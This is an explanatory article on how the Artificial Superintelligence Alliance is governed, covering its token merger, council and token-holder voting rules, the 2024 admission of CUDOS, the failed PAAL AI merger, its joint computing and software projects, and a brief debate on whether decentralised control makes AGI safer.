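# How the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is governed: Humayun Sheikh, Ben Goertzel and the admission of CUDOS

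## Who runs the Alliance and how it makes decisions

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance, is a group of organisations that build AI services on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls them. Its stated aim is to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest human, outside the large technology companies. Three projects founded it in 2024. Fetch.ai runs a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for businesses and their customers. SingularityNET runs a marketplace where developers share and sell AI algorithms and services. Ocean Protocol runs a data exchange and applications that turn the data into predictions. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, joined later in 2024, and Ocean Protocol left in October 2025.

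The Alliance's chairman is Humayun Sheikh, the founder and chief executive of Fetch.ai and an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Its chief executive is Ben Goertzel, who is also the founder, chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET. The Alliance is much more loosely organised than an ordinary company because its founders merged their tokens but kept nearly everything else separate.

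### What the founders merged

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Before 2024 each project had its own token (FET for Fetch.ai, AGIX for SingularityNET, OCEAN for Ocean Protocol), which customers needed to buy that project's services. On 27 March 2024 Fetch.ai announced, in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, that the three tokens would merge. FET would be the base and be renamed ASI. AGIX and OCEAN holders could exchange their tokens at fixed rates, with no deadline, receiving 0.433350 ASI for each AGIX and 0.433226 for each OCEAN. The founders planned to create about 1.48 billion new tokens, 867 million for AGIX holders and 611 million for OCEAN holders, which would bring the total to 2.63 billion.

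The renaming of the shared token went slowly. Goertzel explained in autumn 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 260*), that the exchanges first had to agree to it. In April 2025 the Alliance still called the token FET on its website.

The organisations did not merge. Fetch.ai promised in its announcement that each foundation would remain an independent legal entity with its existing leadership, staff and treasury, and that each was "still free to do as they like". Two teams could work on the same problem in different ways if they saw no reason to work together. The founders put the Alliance's combined value at $7.5 billion, but this was the market price of the tokens multiplied by the total number that would ever exist, not a common fund.

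Fetch.ai also promised that all three organisations would put the merger to their communities, with voting to open on 2 April. The blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026) dates the approval to that month and describes "overwhelming support" from token holders. Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a legal analysis from the same month, describes a different process at each organisation. Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times, once on merging the token and once on each of the two partners. SingularityNET needed a supermajority of its holders. Ocean joined without a token-holder vote, so any overwhelming support came from only two of the three communities. The founders entered the Alliance with different ideas of what it took to commit their own organisations.

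### The powers of the chairman and the chief executive

The Alliance's leadership, team and governance pages do not define what its chairman, Sheikh, or its chief executive, Goertzel, may decide. The ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* page says that the two men "lead" the Alliance and that a governing council "will monitor and guide" the merged network's operations. In June 2026 the index of published documents, ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, listed press releases, a roadmap, product pages, scientific papers and many questions about exchanging tokens, but no constitution, articles of association or terms of office. Mayer Brown, which worked from the Alliance's founding prospectus, the Vision Paper of April 2024, reports what the council votes on but mentions no casting vote for the chairman and no separate authority for the chief executive. These sources do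 not establish whether Sheikh may break a tie or whether Goertzel may sign a contract on the Alliance's behalf.

It is clearer that the chief executive has no authority over the members' teams. Goertzel explained on The Jim Rutt Show that the founders did not intend to put him or Ocean's co-founder Trent McConaghy in charge of each other's teams or Fetch.ai's, or to give Fetch.ai authority over theirs.

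In practice Goertzel has acted as a public spokesman and has had some part in shared functions. When the Alliance and SingularityNET jointly appointed a chief marketing officer in July 2025, he welcomed the appointment in both of his capacities, and ASI Alliance (2025) gave a SingularityNET address as the press contact. His two jobs are hard to separate. Sheikh's influence seems to have come early and informally. Goertzel credits him with proposing the token merger and pushing it through, after Goertzel and others had considered similar ideas for some time and found them too troublesome to pursue. A press release from the week of the launch, carried by ITWeb Africa as *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), named four men as joint leaders and did not use the two titles.

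### Council, company, members and token holders

The governing council that the founders first announced had four members: Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and McConaghy and Bruce Pon, the two co-founders of Ocean Protocol. Mayer Brown compares the council to a board of directors but cautions that the two are not exactly alike.

The members also appoint directors to the board of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, the Singapore company through which they run the Alliance. This became clear when Ocean resigned, because it gave notice of both the removal of the directors it had appointed and the end of its membership. The Alliance has blurred the distinction between council and board in its publicity. An older version of its homepage, ASI Alliance's *VOTE CONCLUDED*, introduced Pon, McConaghy and Janet Adams, the chief operating officer of SingularityNET, each as a board director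 "in" the Alliance's council. The council and the board may have been the same people, but the Alliance has not published a list of the company's directors that would show whether they were.

The members govern themselves. According to the ASI Alliance's *Governance* page as of April 2025, Fetch.ai's token holders vote on network upgrades, funding and operating settings, and SingularityNET's community votes on grants. CUDOS keeps its own votes on infrastructure. Ocean has closed its token-holder organisation, and its foundation manages its core technology. The Alliance describes each of these arrangements as autonomous, but adds that "all decisions now consolidate under $FET". These claims are hard to reconcile, because anyone who buys FET can vote on a member's affairs without any previous involvement with that member. The page does not mention the council or the company, so someone who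 read only that page would conclude that token holders run the Alliance.

Token holders do have a formal part, but only in certain decisions.

### The voting rule

According to Mayer Brown's account of the Vision Paper, admitting a new project, increasing the supply of the shared token, and changing the constitution of the council each require a two-thirds vote of the council, followed by a majority vote of the token holders. The council may put other important matters through the same procedure. Decisions that pass both votes become binding only after each of the three founding foundations ratifies them.

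A proposal needs a two-thirds majority, which means three of the council's four votes. Pon and McConaghy both represented Ocean and could block any proposal by voting together. Sheikh and Goertzel, whose organisations had one seat each, could block one only by voting with each other or with one of Ocean's members. Ocean therefore had the strongest position on the council, although its holders had the smallest share of the new token. The planned allocation was about 44% for the original FET holders, 33% for AGIX holders and 23% for OCEAN holders.

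The April 2024 version of ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* includes a biography of Adams beside those of the other four, but the text above the biographies assigns her no role on the council. If she had a vote, a proposal would need four of the five votes to reach two thirds, and any two people could still block it. SingularityNET would then have two seats and, like Ocean, could block a proposal by itself. Fetch.ai, which supplied the chairman and the base token, would be the only founder unable to block a proposal in the council by itself.

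All of this assumes that the two-thirds threshold applies to every seat. Mayer Brown writes of a "2/3 vote of the Council" but does not say how abstentions or absences are counted. If only votes cast count, one absence from Ocean would have let Sheikh and Goertzel win a vote on the four-person council by two to one.

The token-holder vote, by contrast, is weighted by the number of tokens held and requires a minimum turnout under Fetch.ai's system, which the Alliance calls the backbone of voting across the group. Holders may delegate their votes to validators, who operate the computers that keep the network's ledger. A majority of token holders therefore means a majority of the tokens voted, and a few large holders can outweigh thousands of small ones. If everyone had voted with their original group, the original FET holders would have needed support from either the AGIX or the OCEAN holders,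 who together could have outvoted them.

Ratification affects the balance of power between the founders more than either vote does. Fetch.ai could not block a proposal with its single seat, but its foundation could refuse to ratify one, and so could each of the others, which gave every founder a veto. Ocean's two seats also let it block a proposal earlier and more quietly, before it reached the token holders.

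Neither the Alliance nor Mayer Brown states that the directors of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd must follow the two-thirds rule, and the one board decision on public record shows no sign that they did. In October 2025, in ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the directors announced that they would suspend the conversion bridge, the software through which holders exchange older tokens for FET. They cited prudence and mentioned no vote by the council or the token holders. This may not have broken the rule, since suspending an exchange is not on the list of reserved decisions. But the founders had promised holders in March 2024 that they could swap at any time, even ten years later, and the directors could suspend the swaps without asking them. The directors also said they were taking legal advice on whether they could let the community decide what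 happens to 110 million unconverted FET.

### The case for the structure and the case against it

Mayer Brown's lawyers see the Alliance as close to a joint venture, in which separate businesses set up a jointly owned entity for a common project and keep their own assets and liabilities out of it. They contrast it with the merger of Rari Capital and Fei Protocol, the largest earlier combination of two such blockchain projects. They think joint ventures suit three or more partners because the partners can set out in advance how many directors each appoints, who votes on what and how to break a deadlock. Each partner also still has its own business to return to if the venture fails. Mayer Brown reports no deadlock procedure for the Alliance, an odd gap given that two votes on its four-member council can block a proposal.

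The firm's most serious criticism is that the council and the foundations owe token holders no fiduciary duties, which legally oblige directors of an ordinary company to put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. The council's members also kept operating posts in their own organisations. A FET holder who believed that Sheikh had favoured Fetch.ai, or that Goertzel had favoured SingularityNET, would lack the legal claim that a shareholder might have, and could not count on seeing the accounts.

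Mayer Brown also expected the layers to slow decisions down. Ocean later called the Alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow", according to Hayes's *Beyond the Token Merger*, which adds that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's account. Ocean was explaining its own departure at the time, so its complaint is weak support for Mayer Brown's prediction.

A third, more technical problem is that each foundation had to ratify major decisions, but the tokens its community had voted with were due to be merged into FET, which left it unclear who would ratify. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that conversion was voluntary and that unconverted tokens stayed valid, and CryptoRank counted some 37,000 holders with a total of 270 million OCEAN at the time of Ocean's exit. But SingularityNET had moved all its voting to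 FET by April 2025, and Ocean had no token-holder organisation left. If a foundation's community is now the holders of FET, ratification means asking the same voters twice. If the foundation's managers ratify instead, token holders have no say at that stage. Mayer Brown raised the question in 2024, and the Alliance's governance page has no answer to it.

Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that he and McConaghy had known each other for years and had often discussed working together, but little came of it because each was busy with his own project. A shared token gave them both a financial reason to make the time. They had considered full mergers with other projects and judged them too cumbersome. McConaghy argued that joining the tokens alone brought a larger market and more visibility, and that any further cooperation was a bonus. He compared the result to a vertically integrated company,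 one that owns each stage of its production, whose units each keep their own profit and loss. Goertzel wanted the weight of a large organisation with the agility of small ones, and conceded that nobody could balance the two perfectly.

Mayer Brown and the founders both describe cooperation between the projects as optional. The lawyers concluded that holders could be sure their tokens would merge, but not that the projects would ever build anything together. McConaghy saw optional cooperation as the reason the merger could happen at all. His argument is stronger on feasibility, since the founders had passed over full mergers for years and completed this merger within months. The lawyers' point concerns what token holders got in return, since the founders offered an incentive to cooperate where a joint-venture contract could have required it.

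### The leadership in 2026

In April 2026 the ASI Alliance's *Team* page still listed Goertzel as chief executive and Sheikh as chairman. It also listed Matt Hawkins, the founder and chief executive of CUDOS, and Adams, again as a board director in the council. Pon and McConaghy were no longer listed.

In May 2026, seven months after Ocean resigned, the Alliance's leadership page, which describes the council, still stated that Pon and McConaghy "will represent Ocean Protocol". Someone had edited the page since 2024, because both men's biographies were missing while those of Goertzel, Sheikh and Adams remained. By June, the front page of the Alliance's documentation, *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, described the Alliance as a collective "formed by Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS", omitting Ocean, one of its three founders, and including CUDOS, which joined months later.

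The Alliance has not announced whether anyone took over Ocean's two council seats. Hawkins has no council title on its team page. If the four people on that page form the council, a proposal again needs three votes, and SingularityNET now holds the two seats needed to block one.

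## How CUDOS joined in 2024

CUDOS was the first organisation to join the Alliance after its founding. It was a cloud computing marketplace where customers rented machines from independent suppliers around the world. The project ran its own blockchain, and its token, also called CUDOS, was used for payment and voting.

### CUDOS and CUDO Compute

Matt Hawkins, who led CUDOS, had earlier founded and sold C4L, which ByteTree's *Kudos to Cudos* (2021) described as one of Britain's biggest cloud providers. In 2017 he set up a company called Cudo, and the CUDOS network worked alongside it. The investment firm Outlier Ventures described CUDOS as a decentralised layer that Cudo had added to its business. An August 2024 press release, published in the Observer-Reporter as *Cudo to Power the Latest AI Infrastructure Worldwide* (2024), presented the services CUDO Compute and CUDOS Intercloud as parts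 of one "CUDO network". Intercloud was for blockchain companies that wanted to pay from a digital wallet and avoid lengthy identity checks.

Only the blockchain side joined the Alliance. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) dealt with the CUDOS token, its blockchain and its computing marketplace, and did not mention Cudo or CUDO Compute. The press release credited the network with more than 500,000 hours of AI computing sold, but that total covered both the marketplace and CUDO Compute, so it is hard to judge how much business the Alliance was gaining.

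The Alliance wanted cheap access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In Fetch.ai's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Proposes Addition of Cloud Compute Infrastructure Provider CUDOS* (2024), the partners claimed that CUDOS could supply Nvidia's H100 chips at about half of Amazon's price, stretching the $153 million that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET were investing in hardware. They published no price comparison. They also described access to "thousands" of GPUs, but the Alliance would be renting these from other people.

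Sheikh expected CUDOS to help the Alliance build "robust revenue models" and earn money from equipment it already had. Goertzel hoped that CUDOS would make it easier for hardware owners to join the network and for developers of AI agents to find suitable machines. Hawkins spoke of building a "vertically integrated" set of AI services, from hardware to applications. FET holders would also be able to pay for computing with their tokens and receive a discount for staking them, which means locking them up to help secure a blockchain.

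### The votes of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the Alliance published its proposal to admit CUDOS. The merger needed a majority in each of the Alliance and CUDOS communities, and both voted from 19 to 24 September.

In the Alliance's vote, FET holders could take part if they had staked their tokens or held them in a personal wallet on one of three blockchains (Ethereum, Cardano or BNB Chain), but not if they kept them on an exchange or had lent them to trading pools. Holders of AGIX and OCEAN had to convert to FET first. AGIX holders on Cardano had little time to do this, because the conversion tool was due to open on 14 September and the Alliance planned to record everyone's balance on the 19th. CUDOS let people vote only with tokens staked on its own chain, so those who held CUDOS on Ethereum could not vote on whether their token would continue to exist.

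The Alliance collected votes on Fetch.ai's blockchain and on a SingularityNET website. The proposal included no method for combining the two counts and no minimum turnout.

On 27 September the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance announced that CUDOS was now its fourth project, but gave no vote count or turnout. The only figure, "over 96%" of votes in favour, comes from CUDOS's *Main Merger Events*, which does not specify whether it applies to each side separately or to both combined.

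A percentage in favour also means little without the turnout. In April 2024, when Fetch.ai's stakers voted on merging with AGIX, 99.55% of the votes were in favour, about 240.8 million FET against 1.1 million. But turnout was 43.79%, according to Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024), and the vote needed 40% to count. If a tenth of the tokens voted had stayed out, the vote would have failed. Neither organisation's announcement shows whether Proposal 31, the September ballot on Fetch.ai's chain, passed comfortably or narrowly.

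Under the Alliance's voting rule, the governing council also had to approve the admission beforehand, and the founding foundations had to ratify it afterwards. The proposal and the two announcements mention neither step. Fetch.ai wrote on 11 September that the merger depended on the two communities' approval, and the Alliance treated the matter as settled three days after voting ended.

The council may have voted in private, since the Alliance itself formally proposed the plan. Sheikh and Goertzel endorsed it in both announcements, which would account for two of the three votes needed. The third had to come from Ocean's Pon or McConaghy, and neither announcement quotes them. That doesn't suggest they objected, but outsiders cannot confirm from these documents that the Alliance followed its own rule the first time it admitted a member.

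### What CUDOS holders paid and received

The Alliance set the exchange rate from 30-day average prices and fixed it before the announcement so that speculation could not move it. The base rate was 112.427 CUDOS for one FET. The Alliance then took a 5% fee by dividing that rate by 0.95, which raised it to 118.344. CUDOS rose more than 12% in a day on news of the proposed merger, crypto.news reported in *CUDOS token surges amid ASI merger proposal*.

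Someone with 10,000 CUDOS would have received about 88.9 FET at the base rate. After the fee the same person received about 84.5.

The official documents made these simple terms confusing. The proposal calls 112.427 the "merger rate" and 118.344 the "conversion ratio", while Fetch.ai's announcement of the same day swaps the two labels. The proposal also gives an average price of about $0.00845. One CUDOS converted to almost exactly 0.00845 FET after the fee, so the figure looks like an exchange ratio mislabeled as a dollar price.

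The 10 billion CUDOS corresponded to 88,946,756 new FET at the base rate. These would increase the total supply of FET from about 2.631 billion to 2.719 billion, or by about 3.4%, and would make up 3.27% of the enlarged supply. The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member* confused the two measures and reported that the merger would increase supply "by 3.27% million". Each existing FET holder's share of the total would shrink by about 3.3%.

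The new supply evidently included the fee, because the Alliance calculated the increase at the base rate. If every CUDOS token converted, the fee would come to about 4.4 million FET, worth roughly $5.9 million at the $1.33 price that The Defiant quoted that week. Fetch.ai announced that the fee would go to the Alliance for marketing, research and development, integration, legal fees and any other costs of the merger. It did not identify the legal entity or account that would hold the money, or who would approve the spending. The Alliance's members kept separate treasuries, so this was one of the few sums that belonged to all of them. Token holders approved the fee without a published budget for it.

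The Alliance also released public holders' FET gradually over three months, so the person with 84.5 FET would get about 28 a month. CUDOS's own treasury had to wait ten months. Such delays, known as vesting, keep newcomers from selling everything at once and pushing the price down. The Alliance said it applied both the fee and the vesting because CUDOS was a "non-founding member".

### The move to Fetch.ai's blockchain

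From 26 September, the day before the Alliance announced the result, holders with CUDOS tokens on Ethereum could swap them through a website run by SingularityDAO, a trading platform. Holders with tokens on CUDOS's own chain did not have to do anything, because the Alliance planned to close that chain and copy its balances onto Fetch.ai's.

Closing the chain required another vote. Fetch.ai's *Finalizing the Integration of CUDOS into Fetch.ai's Mainnet and the ASI Alliance* (2024), published on 23 October, asked the community to approve Proposal 33, a software upgrade that would transfer all balances, staked tokens and rewards. Fetch.ai included unrelated repairs in the same upgrade, so voters could not reject the transfer without also rejecting the repairs. One repair let users who had been waiting for funds since a 2021 migration withdraw them immediately.

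CUDOS says its chain finished merging with Fetch.ai's on 28 October. Thirty CUDOS validators moved to Fetch.ai's chain, bringing the total there to 91, according to DePIN Hub's *CUDOS Completes Merger with ASI Alliance, Token Migration Successful* (2024). Some holders had staked their tokens through validators that chose not to move. The Alliance's plan reassigned those tokens to validators that CUDOS managed. These validators could vote with the tokens, so CUDOS stood to gain some influence from holders who did nothing.

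That influence was limited because votes on Fetch.ai's chain are weighted by tokens, although CUDOS's validators were a third of the total by number. Even if every CUDOS holder had converted and voted together, they would have had about 3% of all FET.

Before the closure, the Alliance advised holders to withdraw their CUDOS from exchanges. *Crypto.com Supports the CUDOS (CUDOS) and Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Token Merger* gives 30 September as the exchange's last day for CUDOS withdrawals. After the old blockchain closed, some people sent CUDOS back to it from another blockchain, which locked their tokens permanently. Fetch.ai's *IBC transfers* explains how they can claim FET instead if they still have the private key of the account they sent from.

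### What membership gave CUDOS

Like the founders, CUDOS merged its token and kept its organisation, but it also gave up its blockchain. It gained a share in FET, new potential customers and a place in the Alliance's publicity.

CUDOS does not appear to have received any power over the Alliance as an organisation. Neither the proposal nor the announcement of the result offers CUDOS a seat on the governing council or a right to appoint directors to Superintelligence Alliance Ltd. Under the voting rule, changing the council would have required a token-holder vote. The Alliance's online archive of proposals and announcements lists no such vote, but this is weak evidence because the archive omits at least one other proposal from that autumn. An Alliance page that profiles both Hawkins and Sheikh gives Sheikh's title in the Alliance but describes Hawkins only as the chief executive and founder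 of CUDOS.

CUDOS also had no part in ratification, so it lacked the veto that each founder held. Hawkins may have had informal influence, but formally CUDOS had to persuade the token holders of other projects.

### The failed admission of PAAL AI

Two weeks after the chains merged, the Alliance tried a similar merger with PAAL AI, which makes chatbots for messaging services such as Telegram and Discord. Its *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024) for PAAL, published on 12 November 2024, set harsher terms than those for CUDOS. Holders would pay the same 5% fee and another 5% towards rewards for people who staked FET, so 10,000 PAAL would convert to about 1,442 FET instead of 1,603. They would also wait 180 days for their FET, twice as long as CUDOS's public holders. The merger would have created 160 million FET, nearly twice as many as the CUDOS merger.

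The Alliance planned a vote for 18 to 23 November, but it never took place. PAAL's price fell 65% after the announcement, FullyCrypto reported, and token holders, angry about the waiting period and the fee, made clear that they would vote against the plan. PAAL withdrew on 13 November, one day after the date on the proposal. It admitted "missteps in timing and communication" and said the two sides would look for ways to work together without a merger.

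A 10% deduction cannot by itself explain a 65% fall. The waiting period probably caused more of it, because holders who feared that FET would drop over the next six months could avoid that risk only by selling PAAL immediately, and each sale gave other holders more reason to sell. CUDOS holders had faced a milder version of the same terms, and the price of their token had risen.

PAAL's holders therefore stopped an admission by selling and protesting in public, without casting a vote. The Alliance's proposal had listed only FET holders as voters, although FullyCrypto's account implies that PAAL's community also expected a vote. PAAL's withdrawal statement also mentions discussions with "the council", which the Alliance did not mention in either of its CUDOS announcements.

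## What the members planned and built together

Work that carries the Alliance's name falls into three groups: services that members run jointly, products of a single member under the shared label, and plans that the Alliance has announced but not finished. Only ASI:Cloud, which rents out AI computing, is clearly a joint service.

| Project | Group | Date | State in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
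| ASI:Cloud | Joint: SingularityNET and CUDOS | Beta in September 2025 | Open to customers since December 2025 |
| Fetch Compute | One member: Fetch.ai | Announced in March 2024 | No published count of chips |
| Swedish computing cluster | One member: SingularityNET | December 2025 | First phase running |
| Hyperon and MeTTa | One member: SingularityNET | Alpha version in November 2025 | Early version for developers |
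| ASI-1 Mini | One member: Fetch.ai | On ASI:Cloud by September 2025 | Available |
| ASI:Create | Plan, partly delivered | Due in the third quarter of 2025 | Closed trial from February 2026 |
| ASI:Chain | Plan, in testing | First public test network in November 2025 | Still on test networks in November 2026 |

### The $153 million in hardware

In its proposal to admit CUDOS, ASI Alliance (2024) described Fetch.ai and SingularityNET's $153 million of spending on graphics processors as a foundation for its mission. Most of that money was for Fetch Compute, a service to which Fetch.ai had committed $100 million from its own Ecosystem Fund on 5 March 2024, three weeks before the founders announced their merger. According to *Fetch.ai Secures Advanced GPUs Following $100 Million Infrastructure Investment* (2024), the company planned to install Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips and to reward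 people who staked FET with credits for computing time.

That leaves $53 million for SingularityNET. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Blockchain-based AI startup to invest in data center modules from Ecoblox*, its purchases included a modular data centre with Nvidia L40S chips, AMD processors, server racks from Tenstorrent, and servers with Nvidia's H200 and GB200 systems. Fetch.ai gave no quantities when it announced its plan, and the Alliance gave none when it added the two sums. The $153 million is therefore what the two organisations said they would invest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it paid for working machines.

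The sum was small by the standards of the largest AI companies. If the two organisations had spent all of it on H100s at $30,000 each, they would have had about 5,100 chips, enough to fill 27 of Ecoblox's container-sized data centres. With their servers, the chips would have drawn roughly 7 megawatts, whereas the largest AI data centres operating in 2026 draw hundreds.

### ASI:Cloud and the Swedish cluster

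CUDOS and SingularityNET opened ASI:Cloud as a beta on 23 September 2025. Developers use it to run language models on other people's hardware and pay by the token (here a fragment of text, not a blockchain token). SingularityNET supplies the software that runs the models, and CUDOS supplies machines in 13 regions, according to ASI Alliance (2025). On 17 December, the Alliance announced that the service was handling live work, in *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025). Customers could log in with a digital wallet, without an identity check, and pay in FET or in stablecoins, which track an ordinary currency. The September and December announcements do not give the number of customers or explain how the two members divide costs and income.

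The service grew out of an existing CUDOS product. SingularityNET's roadmap identified it as the former CUDOS Intercloud, and at the launch, CUDOS's head of product called it "our GPU Cloud platform, under the ASI Alliance brand". The joint label is still fair because SingularityNET added the service that runs the models. Fetch.ai had a smaller part. SingularityNET's *ASI Cloud Launches* (2025) lists Fetch.ai's ASI-1 Mini among the models offered at the beta launch.

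Singularity Compute, SingularityNET's for-profit infrastructure company, switched on the first phase of its Swedish cluster on 2 December 2025, as Bondarev (2025) reported in *Singularity Compute Activates First Enterprise-Grade NVIDIA GPU Cluster*. The cluster is in a data centre run by Conapto, a Swedish company. Businesses can rent the machines directly, and they also power ASI:Cloud. CUDO, the company associated with CUDOS that stayed outside the Alliance, manages the cluster, according to Dataconomy's *Singularity Compute launches NVIDIA GPU cluster to supercharge enterprise AI* (2025). ASI:Cloud, the Alliance's joint service, therefore depends partly on a company over which the Alliance has no formal authority. Miller (2025), in *Singularity Compute Launches First Enterprise-Grade GPU Cluster in Sweden to Empower AI*, reported plans for more clusters but did not give the number of chips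 or the cost, so it is unclear how much of the $53 million went into this one.

None of these launches tested the 2024 claim that CUDOS could supply H100s at about half of Amazon's price. In December 2025 the Alliance put the usual price of an H100 on large clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's at $3.90 to $6.98 an hour, but it gave ASI:Cloud's price per token, starting at $0.07 per million input tokens. A customer who rented an H100 for $3.90 an hour would have to process about 56 million input tokens in that hour to match this rate, and whether that is possible depends on the model and the software. The Alliance did not compare its price with what other companies charged per token for the same models.

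### Hyperon and MeTTa

Goertzel hopes to reach AGI with software called OpenCog Hyperon. The Alliance presents it as part of the shared "innovation stack", but also describes it as SingularityNET's architecture. Most current AI consists of neural networks, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and store them as numbers. Hyperon combines them with explicit logic and evolutionary learning, in which a computer generates many variants of a program and keeps the better ones.

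Its central component is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a metagraph. Each link in an ordinary graph joins two points, but a link in a metagraph can join several points or other links. This lets the system record a statement about another statement, such as how likely it is to be true.

MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk, is the programming language for working on this store. A MeTTa program looks for a pattern and replaces it with another. Given the fact that Socrates is a man and the rule that all men are mortal, it can add the fact that Socrates is mortal. MeTTa programs are themselves part of the metagraph, as *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains, so the rule is in the same store as the fact, and another program can find and rewrite the rule. In principle, a system could improve its own methods of reasoning this way. Goertzel calls MeTTa a "language of thought" for AGI. *Reflective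 Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), which set the language out formally, did not argue in detail that it could serve as one.

SingularityNET and its partners released Hyperon Alpha 1 in November 2025. Goertzel said they now had very fast versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, but that work remained. According to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, the software was fast on sparse tasks, which involve a few connections among many, and later modules would speed up denser ones. The lack of those modules was a large gap, because neural networks rely on dense calculation and Hyperon is supposed to work with them. The announcement included no results from reasoning tests, so the case for Hyperon as a route to AGI still rested on its design.

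### Fetch.ai's model and its agents

ASI-1 Mini is a more conventional product, a language model that its promoters describe as cheap to run. 21Shares' *Factsheet AFET* credits the Alliance with it and calls it the first "Web3-native" large language model (Web3 is a common name for blockchain-based internet services). The Alliance's profile on the token marketplace OpenSea attributes the model to Fetch.ai, which by 2026 offered it as the lighter version of a larger model, asi1.

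Fetch.ai also runs Agentverse, where developers host AI agents and list them in a public register. Fetch.ai has claimed 2.7 to 3 million agents. Hayes contrasted that with just over 36,000 and credited the lower number to an independent audit. But the audit, Dey and Viradecha's *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), cited the number from a writer named Kantor, who had queried the register directly. Dey and Viradecha could not count the agents through Agentverse's search, which stops at 10,000 results. Developers can register an agent without anyone's approval, so even the lower number does not show how many agents do useful work.

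Dey and Viradecha tested the functions that Agentverse offers to outside software. Of about 204 documented functions, 29 worked fully with a standard access key and another 15 needed further authorisation or settings. Many of the others returned a "not found" error. They also listed 62 missing capabilities but still judged Agentverse the strongest decentralised foundation available for such a platform.

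### ASI:Chain and the roadmap

ASI:Chain is a planned blockchain on which AI agents would pay each other, share information and coordinate their work. An ordinary blockchain adds blocks of records one after another, but ASI:Chain uses a blockDAG, in which a block can follow several earlier ones, so that many computers can add blocks at once. The designers also divide the network into shards, sections that handle separate work and can each use a different method of agreeing on the records. In *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025), Goertzel gave the example of one method for high-frequency trading and another for regions with unreliable internet.

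Developers would use MeTTa to write the chain's smart contracts, which are programs that the network runs. Goertzel said in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* that such a contract could explore several courses of action before committing to one. It has to commit predictably, because if the network's computers reached different answers, they would disagree about the records.

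Morgan (2025), in *Goodbye Cloud, Hello ASI Chain*, reported the chain's launch on 31 July 2025. The Alliance opened the public DevNet, an early test network for developers, on 26 November 2025. Dey and Viradecha wrote that the chain had reached TestNet, the next stage, by the second quarter of 2026, but Hayes still placed it in DevNet at the end of July.

BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (April 2026) gave a target of late 2026 or early 2027 for launching the live network. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) News Update* (2026), an automated summary from 16 November, repeated that window but reported no firm date. The newest development it listed was a wallet that could make transfers to test networks.

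In its roadmap for 2025, the ASI Alliance grouped its aims under ecosystem, applications, AI models and infrastructure. SingularityNET's roadmap is easier to check because it gives a quarter for each project. SingularityNET planned the language-model service on ASI:Cloud for the last quarter of 2025 and delivered it on time. The first release of ASI:Create, a workspace for building AI projects, was due in the third quarter, but only a closed trial had begun by February 2026. SingularityNET also planned to release four Hyperon components by the middle of 2025, for reasoning under uncertainty, directing attention, evolving programs and finding patterns, but the announcement of Hyperon Alpha 1 in November 2025 did not mention any of them.

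The Alliance had commercial plans for ASI:Train, a scheme for training specialised models in which token holders could stake. Its first model, Cortex, was for robots. The Defiant's *ASI Alliance Revolutionizes AI Earning with ASI Train* estimated the model's revenue at more than $10 million a year and, on that basis, its value at over $100 million, although Cortex still needed extensive training. The Alliance's late-2025 announcements about ASI:Cloud and ASI:Chain did not mention Cortex.

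### Would decentralised control make AGI safer?

The founders justify these projects by arguing that AGI is dangerous if a few companies control it, that spreading control reduces the danger, and that the Alliance spreads control.

The Alliance objects that a few large technology companies keep the most capable AI "behind closed doors". The worry is reasonable, since the heads of those companies could use AGI for their own ends and outsiders might be unable to stop them. But governments can inspect a handful of companies more easily than thousands of developers, and can more easily get them to agree to slow down. Goertzel comes closest to replying to this in his DL News interview, where he says that open AGI would be a global commons, like the internet or Linux, and that political leaders would then find it harder to present AI as a race between countries. Less of a race would leave more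 room for caution, but the internet is a doubtful precedent because countries compete hard over the technology that runs on it.

Spreading control could also make a disaster more likely. If a hundred groups have a dangerous system instead of one, safety depends on the least cautious of them. If each independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would is about 63%. Goertzel answers that developers can verify what MeTTa code will do before it runs, and that democratic governance prevents malicious changes, with the help of time locks that delay them. These safeguards protect ASI:Chain, but they would not stop someone from copying Hyperon's open code, changing it and running it elsewhere.

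The Alliance spreads control unevenly. Large token holders have more votes than small ones, and the directors of Superintelligence Alliance Ltd suspended the conversion bridge without a vote. Goertzel counts delegated proof of stake, in which token holders choose who runs the network, among the chain's democratic mechanisms, but it also favours large holders. ASI:Cloud runs on Nvidia's chips, and its models at launch included some from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Sheikh argued in 2024 that adding CUDOS would help the Alliance offer "a viable alternative to centralized solutions", and the Alliance added that a network of independent suppliers would not rely on any one provider.

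The open code is a better answer, because people can study and reuse Hyperon without SingularityNET's permission, however the large holders vote. But the same openness would let someone avoid the safeguards on ASI:Chain, so the founders cannot count on both free copying and control by vote.

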